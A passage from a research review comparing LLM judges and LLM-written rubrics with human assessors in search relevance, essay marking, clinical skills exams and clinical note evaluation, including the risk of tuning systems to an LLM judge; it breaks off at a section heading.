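The canceling also depends on who makes the judgments. At TREC, different people judge different queries, so one person's habits affect only a few of them. UMBRELA graded every query, just as o3 wrote every LLM rubric in the Hyperscribe study, and averaging does not remove habits that affect every judgment. For example, UMBRELA graded more leniently than the assessors, giving the top grade to 384 documents that they graded one level lower and to 263 that they also gave the top grade. This leniency leaves the ranking unchanged only if every system benefits equally.

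TREC assessors judge only documents that at least one system ranked highly, and the scoring treats the rest as irrelevant. If every system misses an important document, no system's score falls. This is tolerable when the purpose is to compare systems, but in the same way, comparing clinical notes with one another does not reveal the penicillin allergy that every note omits.

### The dispute over the best systems

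Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments can replace fully manual ones for ranking systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalyzed the same data and disagreed. Weak systems are easy to tell from strong ones, so including them raises tau. Tau was 0.89 across all systems but 0.51 among the 20 that humans ranked highest, where the LLM and the assessors ordered about one pair in four differently. Pairs among those 20 make up about 7% of all pairs of systems but, by a rough count from the two taus, about 30% of the pairs ordered differently. These top systems matter because someone proposing a new search method usually needs to show that it beats the best existing ones.

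*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that a larger and more varied set of systems produces a higher correlation, even if the judge cannot tell the best systems apart. The same caution applies to clinical evaluations that include an obviously poor model for comparison.

The drop to 0.51 is weaker evidence against LLMs than it looks, because a narrower range of quality would lower agreement between two humans too. Upadhyay and colleagues had no second human assessor, so nobody knows how far human agreement would have fallen on the same 20 systems, and with only 27 queries, chance could have had a large effect. There is some evidence that humans also reorder the top systems. On *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, LLM judges' rankings had a tau of 0.79 to 0.87 with the reference ranking and swapped several of the top four systems, but one human annotator's judgments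 moved the third-best system to ninth.

Those figures come from a score that counts the relevant documents among the first ten results, so changing one judgment can move a query's score by 10 percentage points. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarizes similar results, in which LLM judgments reproduced the human ranking for finer-grained scores but not for this one. A clinical rubric with five criteria is coarser still, because one verdict can move the score by 20 points or more.

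*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) examined whether GPT-4's judgments would lead a researcher to different conclusions than human judgments. Among pairs of systems that did not differ significantly under human judgments, between 36% and 67%, depending on the year, did differ significantly on a standard measure under GPT-4's, even with equal numbers of queries. Some systems also moved more than 40 places in the ranking. However, the human and GPT-4 judgments covered different queries, and a second set of human judgments on different queries would also have made some of these pairs differ significantly. The study therefore does not show how much of the disagreement came from GPT-4 and how much from the change of queries.

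Disagreement about individual documents remains large even where rankings agree well. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), a comparison of many LLM judges, some entries had a tau above 0.9 with the human ranking of systems but a kappa of only about 0.18 with the human labels. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested whether LLMs were right for the right reasons. They asked LLMs to pick out the relevant text in Wikipedia articles where human assessors had already highlighted the relevant passages. In one typical setting, the humans had highlighted 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini chose, and the model found 72% of the text they had highlighted. The LLMs did worse when only a small part of a long article was relevant. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model by current standards, so the percentages may be out of date, but the method is worth copying. Clinical researchers could use it to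 ask which sentence of a note led the scorer to its verdict.

### When systems are tuned to the judge

All of these taus describe systems whose developers were mostly not trying to score well with the LLM judge. Clarke and Dietz also tested a case in which a team deliberately used LLM relevance judgments to order its search results. Its entry ranked fifth under UMBRELA but 28th under human assessment.

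They then simulated a field in which everyone does something similar. Each system reordered its results by UMBRELA's grades and was then scored using those same grades. Tau with the human ranking fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where seven of the ten pairs of systems were in the opposite order from the human ranking. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human judgments.

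The reordering improved the results by human standards, because UMBRELA's grades contain information about relevance that a system can use. But once systems have used that information, the remaining differences in their UMBRELA scores are a poor guide to which system people would prefer.

This result applies to clinical AI more directly than anything else in the search literature. A developer who revises a prompt until the LLM rubric's score rises, or who generates ten drafts and keeps the one that scores highest, is tuning the notes to the rubric. A tau measured before the tuning may not hold afterward. The same problem can occur with clinicians' rubrics. LLM-written rubrics carry an added risk, because the model writing the notes and the model writing the rubric may have similar standards for a good note even without any tuning. Scoring the notes with rubrics that the developers never see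 during development would help reveal either problem.

### Weights in clinical skills examinations

Medical schools have long used weighted checklists. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students perform a task at each of several stations, such as examining a patient, and an examiner marks them, often using a checklist. Frank (2006) points out in *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* that doctors who write these checklists often disagree about which items to include and how to weight them. The disagreement is worst for physical examinations, where tradition, training and specialty all influence opinion. Two clinicians' rubrics for the same visit note probably differ for similar reasons.

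*Weighting checklist items and station components on a large-scale OSCE* (2014) reports that past research suggested expert weights make little difference to the reliability or validity of OSCE scores, although some examining boards continued to use them. That finding fits the mathematics of weighted sums. It does not settle how weights affect individual candidates, and the effects on rank order and pass marks need to be considered separately.

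The closest evidence on how weighting affects rank order concerns the weight of a whole examination, not of checklist items. *Impact of integrating objective structured clinical examination into academic student assessment* simulated counting the OSCE for between 10% and 40% of the overall grade at a French medical school, alongside multiple-choice tests. Students in the middle of the ranking moved most, while the top and bottom groups kept the same members. Grades in the middle were close together, so a small change in score could move a student past many others.

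*Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and colleagues, 2020) compared equal weights with differential ones. The choice affected about 3% of candidates overall but about 30% of the borderline group. Both figures can hold if roughly a tenth of candidates are borderline and hardly anyone else is affected. A correlation across all candidates would then look excellent, even though the weights would matter a great deal to borderline candidates. Measures of the examination's quality were also slightly better with differential weights. Homer and colleagues want the weights to match what clinical assessors think is important.

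Clinical notes may be more exposed to this than students are. In the later versions of Hyperscribe, most scores fell between 80 and 100, so any demanding cutoff for release would fall in the range where scores are most concentrated. Changing the weights is also milder than making one action critical, so that a candidate who omits it fails whatever the total score. Such a rule can fail someone near the top of the ranking, which may be what a hospital wants when a note contains a wrong dose.

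### Essay marks and the pass mark

The argument about ranking and equivalence arose earlier in automated essay scoring, where researchers have usually validated a program by its agreement with human marks. Sunkavalli points out that they have also always had to show that the scores are valid for the decisions people base on them. A program that only counts words may agree quite well with human markers as long as better writers write more, but it will stop agreeing once students learn how it works. Even while the agreement lasts, the word counts don't justify a decision about what a student should practice.

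The audit of 12 LLM judges described earlier tests what agreement does not measure. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, except for the pass-mark analysis, which came later and is exploratory. It uses Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the inexpensive judges, and a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 on the Brazilian essays. The percentages are shares of all essays.

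| Nova Lite's scores | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| After removing the average offset, using 100 human-marked essays | 10% | 16% | 26% |

The calibration more than halved the errors but raised the wrong passes from 1% to 16%. That may be a good trade for a student, but in a hospital a wrong pass puts a faulty note in a patient's chart, while a wrong fail only takes a clinician some time to review a sound one. A team that calibrated a strict LLM scorer this way could lower its total error rate while letting through many more dangerous notes. It would do better to choose the adjustment based on how serious each kind of error is.

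The remaining 26% comes mostly from differences in ranking, which removing an offset cannot fix, and Nova Lite's correlation with the human marks was the lowest of the 12. More complex adjustments did no better at the pass mark. Some of the 26% may come from errors in the human marks.

A second set of essays, in English, was marked by two trained raters, which allows a firmer comparison. On one of its tasks, Sunkavalli counted the essays that one rater passed and a second marker failed. The figure was 4% when the second marker was the other trained rater. For the uncalibrated LLM judges, it ranged from 11% to 86%, with a median of 66%. Yet the best LLM judges were not far behind the humans at ranking the essays. Across the four English tasks, their correlations with one rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the other rater. Based on the correlations alone, the best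 judges would have seemed nearly ready to take over the marking.

On two of the four English tasks, the LLM judges were harsher toward better essays, and on another they were harsher toward weaker ones. When the offset depends on quality, a single correction will be wrong at one end of the scale, so a clinical team would have to check for this dependence in its own notes.

One pre-registered result supports using rankings. Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for harshness would change which LLM judge appeared to agree best with humans. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on weighted kappa, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could not have detected reversals smaller than about 0.11, so it does not show that harshness is irrelevant. The result still suggests that a team can choose among judges by their agreement with humans and deal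 with their harshness separately.

The offset may change over time. Scores on the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000 between versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. A school that had switched versions between two years would have seen a large drop in scores even if its students' writing had not got worse. In the audit, rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions reliably detected four of the five version changes, and the smallest change needed about 100 essays. A clinical team that changes its LLM scorer could run the same check without any human marks.

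## Comparing the criteria themselves, and editing responses to test them

Tau compares two rubrics only by the rankings they produce. Comparing the criteria directly can show whether the rubrics require the same things. Shah and colleagues did not do this for the Hyperscribe rubrics, but other researchers have asked LLMs to write rubrics for HealthBench conversations and compared them with the physician-written criteria, which are public.

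### Matching one list against another

Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, write rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations. Another LLM then rated how close each of its criteria was in meaning to each of the physicians', on a scale that converts to a similarity between 0 and 1. Three numbers summarize the result:

precision = average, over the LLM's criteria, of the similarity to the closest physician criterion

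recall = average, over the physicians' criteria, of the similarity to the closest LLM criterion

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a physician writes four criteria and the LLM writes two, each identical to one of the physician's. If the physician's other two criteria have nothing in common with the LLM's, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

Dhole also counts missed criteria, which are physician criteria that no LLM criterion matches above a chosen similarity threshold, and unsupported criteria, which are LLM criteria that no physician criterion matches above that threshold. Dhole calls the unsupported criteria hallucinations, but some may be valid criteria that the physician did not think of.

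F1 was 0.52 when Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics from the conversation alone, and 0.57 when its prompt also contained physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations, the method that gives *RubricRAG* its name. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a match, so it is hard to say whether 0.52 is good. The share of criteria written from the conversation alone that were unsupported rose from 8.7% at a cutoff of 0.1 to 55.7% at a cutoff of 0.2. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of matching on rubrics from three newer LLMs. They got an F1 of about 0.5 with Dhole's prompt, but as little as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other.

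One HealthBench conversation shows what the overlap figures leave out. A person in labor at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric says that, for cord prolapse (when the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby), the response should say to raise the hips and not to push the cord back in. It also deducts points for recommending maneuvers that a person in labor could never perform alone. Qwen3-14B's rubric has criteria for immediate transfer, a list of danger signs and contact with emergency services. These are sensible, but a response could meet them all without mentioning a prolapsed cord.

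Five of the ten criteria in that LLM rubric also have the wrong sign. For example, a response loses 5 points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", which is presumably what the rubric was meant to encourage. The rewards and penalties each add up to 17 points, so a response that met all ten criteria would score zero. Comparing the wording of criteria would not reveal the sign error, because the criterion is about the right subject.

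If such mistakes were common, they would help explain the first row of this table. The table compares five versions of Qwen3-14B's rubrics with the physicians', both in their criteria and in the scores they gave physician-written responses.

| How Qwen3-14B wrote the rubrics | F1 with physicians' criteria | Rank correlation of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the conversation alone | 0.521 | 0.426 | −3.5% |
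| With random example rubrics | 0.548 | 0.466 | 39.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.331 | 13.4% |
| After training on physicians' rubrics | 0.481 | 0.457 | 28.7% |
| With rubrics for similar conversations | 0.567 | 0.545 | 40.8% |
| Physicians' own rubrics | – | 1 | 36.6% |

The same method had the highest F1 and the highest correlation, but the two measures were otherwise largely unrelated. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded similarity to the physicians' criteria among other things, gave the second-highest F1 and the lowest correlation. Training directly on physicians' rubrics gave the lowest F1 and a fairly good correlation. The methods in the first two rows differ by only 0.04 in correlation but by 43 points in average score, a problem also seen in earlier sections.

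These correlations are across conversations, with one response to each. They measure whether two rubrics agree on which conversations got good responses, but not whether they agree on which of several responses to the same question was best.

### Criteria about the right subject with the wrong content

Two criteria can address the same subject but have different requirements. Suppose the clinician's criterion is that the note gives the new lisinopril dose as 20 mg, and the LLM's criterion is that the note gives the new lisinopril dose. A reader would pair these two, but a note that gives the dose as 10 mg meets only the LLM's criterion.

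Research on financial analysis suggests that this difference matters for rankings. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of generating rubrics on three benchmarks of questions about companies and markets, all with expert-written rubrics. One method, Qworld, expands each question into many scenarios and perspectives before writing criteria. When a match did not require the same expected value, Qworld covered more of the experts' criteria than Lee and colleagues' own method. Yet its tau with the experts' rankings was the lowest of the six on all three benchmarks.

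When a match did require the same value, the method with the highest coverage also had the highest tau on two of the three. On one of them, Lee and colleagues' method covered 61% of the expert criteria and had a tau of 0.62, compared with 24% and 0.42 for Qworld. In their method, an LLM researches each expected value before any response exists, and another LLM checks it. For clinical notes, the rubric author would similarly work out the correct dose from the transcript and chart and write it into the criterion, so that the scorer doesn't have to work it out each time.

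### Ranking eight responses to the same question

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement more like the Hyperscribe study did. For each of 300 HealthBench conversations, it collected responses from eight LLMs, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. It ranked the eight by their scores under the physicians' rubric and again under an LLM's rubric, then averaged the rank correlation between the two over the conversations.

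| Rubric author | Spearman correlation | Tau-b | Top response agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 28% |
| GenRubric-14B | 0.32 | 0.26 | 34% |

Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. The last column counts a failure if the LLM's rubric gives its top score to any response that does not get the top score from the physicians' rubric. An LLM rubric so easy that several responses tie with full marks will therefore usually fail.

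A tau of 0.26 means that the two rubrics order about 63% of pairs the same way, if we ignore ties. That tau is well below the 0.42 for the latest version of Hyperscribe, even though eight LLMs of such different strength should be easier to rank than ten notes from similar systems. The compulsory criteria in the Hyperscribe study may explain some of the gap, and the tasks also differ. Chen and colleagues had only one expert rubric per conversation, so they could not compare 0.26 with the agreement between two physicians.

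Agreement was lowest in medicine among the four fields tested. GenRubric-14B's Spearman correlation with the expert rubrics was 0.32 on HealthBench, compared with 0.49 for law, 0.55 for finance and 0.65 for long research reports. Agreement was also much lower among good responses. Across all four fields, GPT-5.2's correlation was 0.43 for all eight responses and 0.17 for the three that the expert rubric scored highest. Some of that drop comes from the narrower range of quality, as with the top search systems in the previous section.

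Chen and colleagues trained GenRubric-14B, a small model, to write rubrics, and no human judged its output during the main part of the training. The model writes eight rubrics for one question. Another LLM writes a response to satisfy each rubric, then scores all the responses under all the rubrics. A rubric earns a higher reward if the response written for it also does well under the other seven, on the theory that a comprehensive rubric leads to a response that is good by most standards. This raised the correlation with experts from 0.38 to 0.46 across the four fields. However, the method does not penalize a response for leaving out something that all eight rubrics also leave out, such as a prolapsed cord.

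Chen and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the LLM that applied the rubrics. When they replaced the scorer, GenRubric-14B's correlation went from 0.46 to 0.44, while that of the untrained model it started from went from 0.16 to 0.23. GenRubric-14B's rubrics still did better, but by a smaller margin. Their paper cites *RubricRAG* and GER-Eval, a 2026 study of LLMs that design and apply their own rubrics, for the concern that LLM-written criteria differ most from human ones on tasks that depend on facts and specialist knowledge, as most medical tasks do.

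### Choosing between two responses with each rubric

None of these comparisons tests whether a person could use the LLM's rubric to reach the right verdict. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 pairs of responses for which earlier datasets recorded a human preference. Human evaluators and an LLM, Gemini, chose the better response in each pair, once with a human-written rubric and once with a rubric Gemini had written. The table gives the share of choices that matched the recorded preference.

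| Evaluator | Human-written rubric | LLM-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 92% | 61% |
| LLM | 83% | 54% |

Guessing would give 50%. Human evaluators did 31 percentage points worse with the LLM's rubric than with the human one. When both used the human rubric, an LLM evaluator did only 9 points worse than the human evaluators. On these pairs, who wrote the rubric mattered far more than who applied it. This is a concern for clinical AI, where most checks against physicians test the scorer rather than the rubric.

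However, the benchmark covers general chat, coding, science, following instructions and refusing unsafe requests, not clinical questions. Zhang and colleagues also chose its 1,147 pairs to be difficult, for example because the worse response was longer or better formatted, or because LLM judges reasoned badly about the pair. The human rubrics had two independent authors and a senior reviewer who reconciled their versions, which is more care than most clinical rubrics get. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs with ordinary human rubrics. Seven LLMs that wrote and applied their own rubrics on the full benchmark all gained 22 to 28 points when they used the human ones instead, so the gap is not just due to one weak LLM. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) drafted five rubrics per question and repeatedly added and removed criteria according to how sample responses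 scored, but still reached only 59.8% accuracy on the benchmark among pairs with clearly different scores.

The criteria also differed a great deal. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched none of the human ones. In one example, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that points out the missing rate and asks for it, while the LLM's rubric rewards correct arithmetic, so it favors a response that assumes 3%. Similarly, if a parent asks for a child's dose without giving the child's weight, a rubric that checks only the multiplication would favor an answer based on a guessed weight.

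On requests that a model should refuse or handle with care, the LLM-written rubrics led to the right choice in only 25% to 39% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, compared with 89% to 95% for human-written rubrics. The LLM had turned each request into a checklist for fulfilling it, so the response that refused scored badly. There are only about 80 such pairs, but a result this far below 50% means that the rubrics tended to favor the wrong response, and more scoring runs would not fix that.

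### Editing a response and watching the other rubric

Matching criteria depends on a judgment about wording, and correlation depends on which responses are in the set. In October 2026, Skalnes and colleagues proposed a test called interventional transfer that partly avoids both problems. They edit a response until it passes or fails one rubric, then measure how the other rubric's verdicts change.

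The procedure starts with an ordinary response to a health question and two rubrics for it, one by physicians and one by an LLM. A scorer marks every criterion in both as met or unmet. An LLM then edits the response as little as possible so that it meets every criterion of one rubric, the target, without seeing the other. The scorer applies the other rubric to the edited response, and the measure is

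transfer when passing = (criteria met after − criteria met before) / criteria unmet before.

For the opposite test, the LLM edits the original response so that it fails every criterion of the target, and

transfer when failing = (criteria met before − criteria met after) / criteria met before.

All the counts come from the rubric that was not the target. The denominator is the number of its criteria that could have moved in the intended direction. A transfer of 1 means that all of these criteria moved in that direction, and 0 means no net change.

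Suppose someone who takes lisinopril asks whether ibuprofen is safe for knee pain. The response warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and suggests acetaminophen instead.

| Rubric | Criteria the response meets | Criteria it does not meet |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's | Warns about blood pressure; suggests acetaminophen | Recommends seeing a doctor; mentions ice and rest |
| Physician's | Warns about blood pressure; suggests acetaminophen | Warns about kidney damage with lisinopril; asks about existing kidney disease; asks how long the person plans to take ibuprofen |

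To make the response pass the LLM's rubric, the editor adds a sentence about seeing a doctor and another about ice and rest. The response still meets two of the physician's criteria, so transfer is (2 − 2) / 3 = 0. To make the response fail the LLM's rubric, the editor removes the warning about blood pressure and the suggestion of acetaminophen. The number of physician criteria met falls from two to none, so transfer is (2 − 0) / 2 = 1. Both rubrics reward the same content in the original response, but there is no overlap in the missing content they would reward.

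The measure is a net count, so an edit can score below zero. If the editor had dropped the acetaminophen to make room for the ice, transfer when passing would have been (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33.

### Agreement on what is present but not on what is missing

Skalnes and colleagues ran the test on 105 HealthBench conversations, 15 from each of its seven themes, excluding the benchmark's hard subset. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra wrote and edited the responses. Three LLMs wrote rubrics from the conversations alone: Qwen3.8-27B (small, open), Deepseek-V4-Flash (larger, open) and Anthropic's Opus-5. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every criterion three times, and the majority verdict counted.

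| Edit to the response | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail the LLM's rubric | Physicians' rubric loses 55–70% of its met criteria |
| Fail the physicians' rubric | LLM's rubric loses 40–65% of its met criteria |
| Pass the LLM's rubric | Physicians' rubric gains significantly only for Opus-5, by 11% of its unmet criteria |
| Pass the physicians' rubric | LLM's rubric gains significantly only for Qwen3.8-27B |

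Editing a response to score worse on one rubric therefore made it score much worse on the other, but editing it to score perfectly on the LLM's rubric barely raised its score on the physicians' rubric. Responses from most of the other LLMs tested showed a similar pattern, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 were exceptions.

The usual measures on the same conversations did not show this. Skalnes and colleagues computed the overlap between criteria, the rank correlation over eight responses, the correlation on physician-written responses, and how often each rubric preferred a physician's response to a deliberately bad one. All four measures fell between 0.3 and 0.75 for all three rubric authors, with few significant differences between them. A reader would have concluded that the three were about equally mediocre. A correlation gives one number for a pair of rubrics on a set of responses,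 so it cannot be high in one direction and low in the other.

Editing for one criterion at a time gave a similar result. In 82% to 87% of cases where the editor made a response meet an LLM criterion it had failed, the response did not improve on any physician criterion. In 47% to 57% of cases where the editor made a response fail an LLM criterion it had met, it did not get worse on any physician criterion.

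A plausible reason is that an LLM's response and an LLM's rubric draw on the same knowledge. The response mostly includes standard advice that any competent author, human or LLM, would also put in a rubric. The physician and the LLM have different ideas about the less standard advice it leaves out. Skalnes and colleagues found some support for this in the wording of the criteria. On the 0-to-9 similarity scale, LLM criteria that the response already met averaged about 4.5 against the closest physician criterion, while unmet ones averaged about 3.5.

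### How much of the loss is deleted text

A simpler explanation, that the edited responses were shorter, probably accounts for a good part of the large losses. The editor usually had to delete text to make a response fail every criterion. Responses that failed the LLM's rubric kept only 42% of their original length, and those that failed the physicians' rubric kept 62%.

If criteria disappeared in proportion to the words deleted, the physicians' rubric would lose 58% of its met criteria in the first case, and the LLM's rubric 38% in the second. The observed losses were 55–70% and 40–65%. Deleting half a response at random might therefore have had much the same effect as carefully editing it to fail a particular rubric. Researchers could settle this with a control edit that removes the same number of words without regard to either rubric, then subtract the resulting loss from the observed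 loss. Skalnes and colleagues cite a similar argument that researchers should compare the effect of changing a prompt with the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

The single-criterion edits are better evidence because those meant to fail a criterion kept 92% of the response on average. They still changed the result on at least one physician criterion in 43–53% of cases, compared with 13–18% for edits meant to pass. But edits meant to fail also changed more of the text, averaging 63 words compared with 29. The difference between the two kinds of edit is probably real but smaller than the whole-rubric results suggest.

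Overlap within the physicians' own rubrics also inflates the count, because deleting one warning can make a response fail two or three criteria. For 53% of the met physician criteria, editing the response to fail that criterion also made it fail at least one other in the same rubric. The corresponding figure for edits that made the response meet an unmet criterion was 29%.

### Rubrics for monitoring and rubrics as targets

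A developer can use a rubric to monitor a system, by checking that each new version is no worse than the last, or to optimize it, by changing the system until the score goes up. The study by Skalnes and colleagues gives more support to monitoring, and it fits the proposal by Shah and colleagues to use LLM-written rubrics for routine testing.

Monitoring can produce false alarms, where the LLM's score drops although a clinician would see no decline, and missed problems, where a clinician would see a decline but the LLM's score doesn't drop. Transfer from the LLM's rubric to the physicians' is relevant to false alarms, and transfer in the other direction is relevant to missed problems. The best rubric author was different for the two errors, so the choice of LLM depends on what the developer wants the rubrics for. When a response failed the physicians' rubric, scores on Deepseek-V4-Flash's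 rubrics fell about 10 percentage points more than scores on the other two LLMs' rubrics, so Deepseek's would be the most likely to register a real decline. Opus-5's rubrics were 6 points better than Deepseek's on false alarms, and 11 points better than Qwen3.8-27B's as a target.

A response that has failed every criterion and lost half its text is an extreme case that people would notice without a rubric. The declines that matter in a hospital are more like note 5 in the earlier example, which is complete and brief but has the wrong dose. In the single-criterion results, which are closer to that situation, a newly failed criterion in the LLM's rubric corresponded to no decline under the physicians' about half the time. A large drop in the LLM's score is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a drop of one criterion is only a reason for a clinician to look at the note.

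The case against using LLM rubrics as targets is stronger, at least for systems that are already good. The median score for the last three versions of Hyperscribe was about 95%, so most notes met nearly every criterion. Further gains could come only from the unmet criteria, which is where the LLM and physician criteria had least in common in the HealthBench test. A developer who raised the score on LLM-written rubrics from 95% to 98% would have little reason to think that a clinician would prefer the new notes. The search team that ordered its results by an LLM's relevance judgments had a similar problem.

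However, training a model on LLM-written rubrics can substantially improve its score on physicians' rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, using LLM-written rubrics for 1,204 HealthBench conversations as the reward. They then scored it with physicians' rubrics on 500 other conversations, and it did 20.5% better than before the training. Working back from their published differences, the score rose from about 61% to 73%, which closes nearly a third of the gap to a perfect score.

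The two results are compatible. A rubric of standard advice can improve a 9-billion-parameter model a lot, because the model omits many things that any rubric would include. GPT-5.6-Terra already gives most of that advice. Training also changes how a model answers in general, whereas Skalnes and colleagues made the smallest edit that would satisfy particular criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues gave the LLM that wrote their rubrics a physician-written example response for each conversation, so the rubrics drew partly on physicians' work. They compared two kinds of LLM-written rubric but did not train a model on physician-written rubrics, which would have shown how much better a human-written target is. Some of the gain could also come from longer responses, since HealthBench scores tend to rise with length.

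Developers who use LLM-written rubrics to guide their changes should measure the result with clinician-written rubrics that were not used in tuning, as in the training experiment.

### What the editing test does not cover

Skalnes and colleagues counted every criterion equally, ignoring HealthBench's point values, to test whether two rubrics cover the same concepts regardless of how heavily each concept is weighted. But a transfer of 11% could consist of minor criteria about tone or of urgent warnings, and only the weights would distinguish these. Repeating the calculation with the physicians' point values instead of counts would require no new edits.

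LLMs also did all the editing and scoring. An editor that can recognize a good medical answer may repair or damage more than the target requires, which would raise transfer for reasons unrelated to the rubrics. LLM judges miss omissions in clinical notes, so the scorer may likewise record a criterion as still met after the editor has removed the relevant text. Clinicians could check a sample of the edited responses for both problems.

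The most important missing comparison is between two physicians' rubrics. HealthBench has only one rubric per conversation, so nobody knows how much transfer to expect when experts write both. Two doctors reading the same good response might also agree on its strengths but have different complaints. If passing one doctor's rubric gained only 15% on the other's, Opus-5's 11% would be close to the physician result. If it gained 60%, LLM-written rubrics would be clearly unsuitable as targets. Once the Hyperscribe dataset is public, researchers could test transfer in both directions between every pair of rubrics for each case, two written by clinicians and one by o3.

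## Where LLM judges and clinicians differ in order, scores and decisions

Most comparisons of LLMs with clinicians test the LLM as a scorer, so they provide only indirect evidence about LLMs that write rubrics. They are more directly relevant to the Hyperscribe study, in which one LLM applied every rubric, and to any developer who plans to automate both writing and scoring, since the scorer's errors then add to any flaws in the criteria.

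### Tasks where LLM judges came close to clinicians

In *Evaluating clinical AI summaries with large language models as judges*, Croxford and colleagues (2025) had LLMs rate English summaries of patient records on a standard form, the PDSQI-9. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* that agreement with human raters reached 0.818 and the median difference in scores was zero. A median of zero means that the LLM was neither stricter nor more lenient than the human raters on the typical rating, but it could still have rated some criteria too high and others too low.

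Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied decisions about single answers. Surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic had 1,285 exchanges with an AI assistant that answers questions about preparing for a procedure and recovering from it. Two physicians independently sorted each exchange into one of four categories, according to whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly, and then settled any disagreements. The LLM judge chose the same category in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. Reducing the four categories to correct and incorrect gives this table:

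| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians: correct | 878 | 50 |
| Physicians: incorrect | 35 | 322 |

Staff who reviewed only the exchanges that the judge marked incorrect would read 29% of all exchanges and find 322 of the 357 faulty answers. Whether missing the other 35, about one in ten, is acceptable depends on what those answers told patients and on a margin that somebody has to set beforehand.

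The assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they could miss the same errors. But the judge was not lenient overall. It estimated the assistant's accuracy at 71.1%, slightly below the physicians' estimate of 72.2%. It also had help from a prompt that included approved clinical guidance and detailed decision rules, which the team had refined by comparing the judge's verdicts with physicians' labels on 132 simulated exchanges. Some failures were probably easy to spot too, because the definition of failure included cases where the assistant had no answer to give.

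In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), an LLM jury's scores were closer to an expert panel's than a second human panel's were. At a public hospital in Johannesburg, South Africa, pairs of specialists on the first panel agreed on a diagnosis for each of 300 inpatients, then scored one LLM's diagnosis of the same patient from 1 to 5 on four aspects. The jury's scores were the average of three LLM judges' scores. The second human panel scored the LLM's diagnoses for 30 of the patients. Like the jury, it worked from the first panel's conclusions and did not see the patients' records.

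| Aspect scored | Spearman, jury | Spearman, second panel | Kappa, jury | Kappa, second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury's lead is large on rank correlation but small on weighted kappa, probably because the jury was about one point stricter than the specialists on the 1-to-5 scale, which lowers kappa but not Spearman correlation. The second panel's figures are also imprecise, since with only 30 patients a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.66. Averaging three judges also removes some noise from the jury's score, as in the MedHELM comparison.

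Bassett and colleagues corrected the strictness with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from the jury's scores to the specialists' so that a higher jury score never maps to a lower specialist score. This removed the average offset but bunched the scores near the top. The difference between the best and worst systems' scores fell from 29% to 13%. A team could use the corrected scores to estimate what specialists would have given, but would find it harder to tell good systems apart.

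Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, used a fairer human baseline. Their benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 German exam questions with answers from five LLMs, and ten physicians marked the answers to the same 200 questions. The best of nine LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority. When each physician was compared with the majority of the other nine, the average kappa was 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash therefore marked these answers about as well as a typical physician on the panel, though its 95% interval, 0.619 to 0.754, means its agreement could be modestly lower. The second-best judge reached only 0.616. Each answer was a missing word or short term, and the judges were given the reference answer, so the task was much narrower than scoring a visit note.

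### The same favorite but a different order

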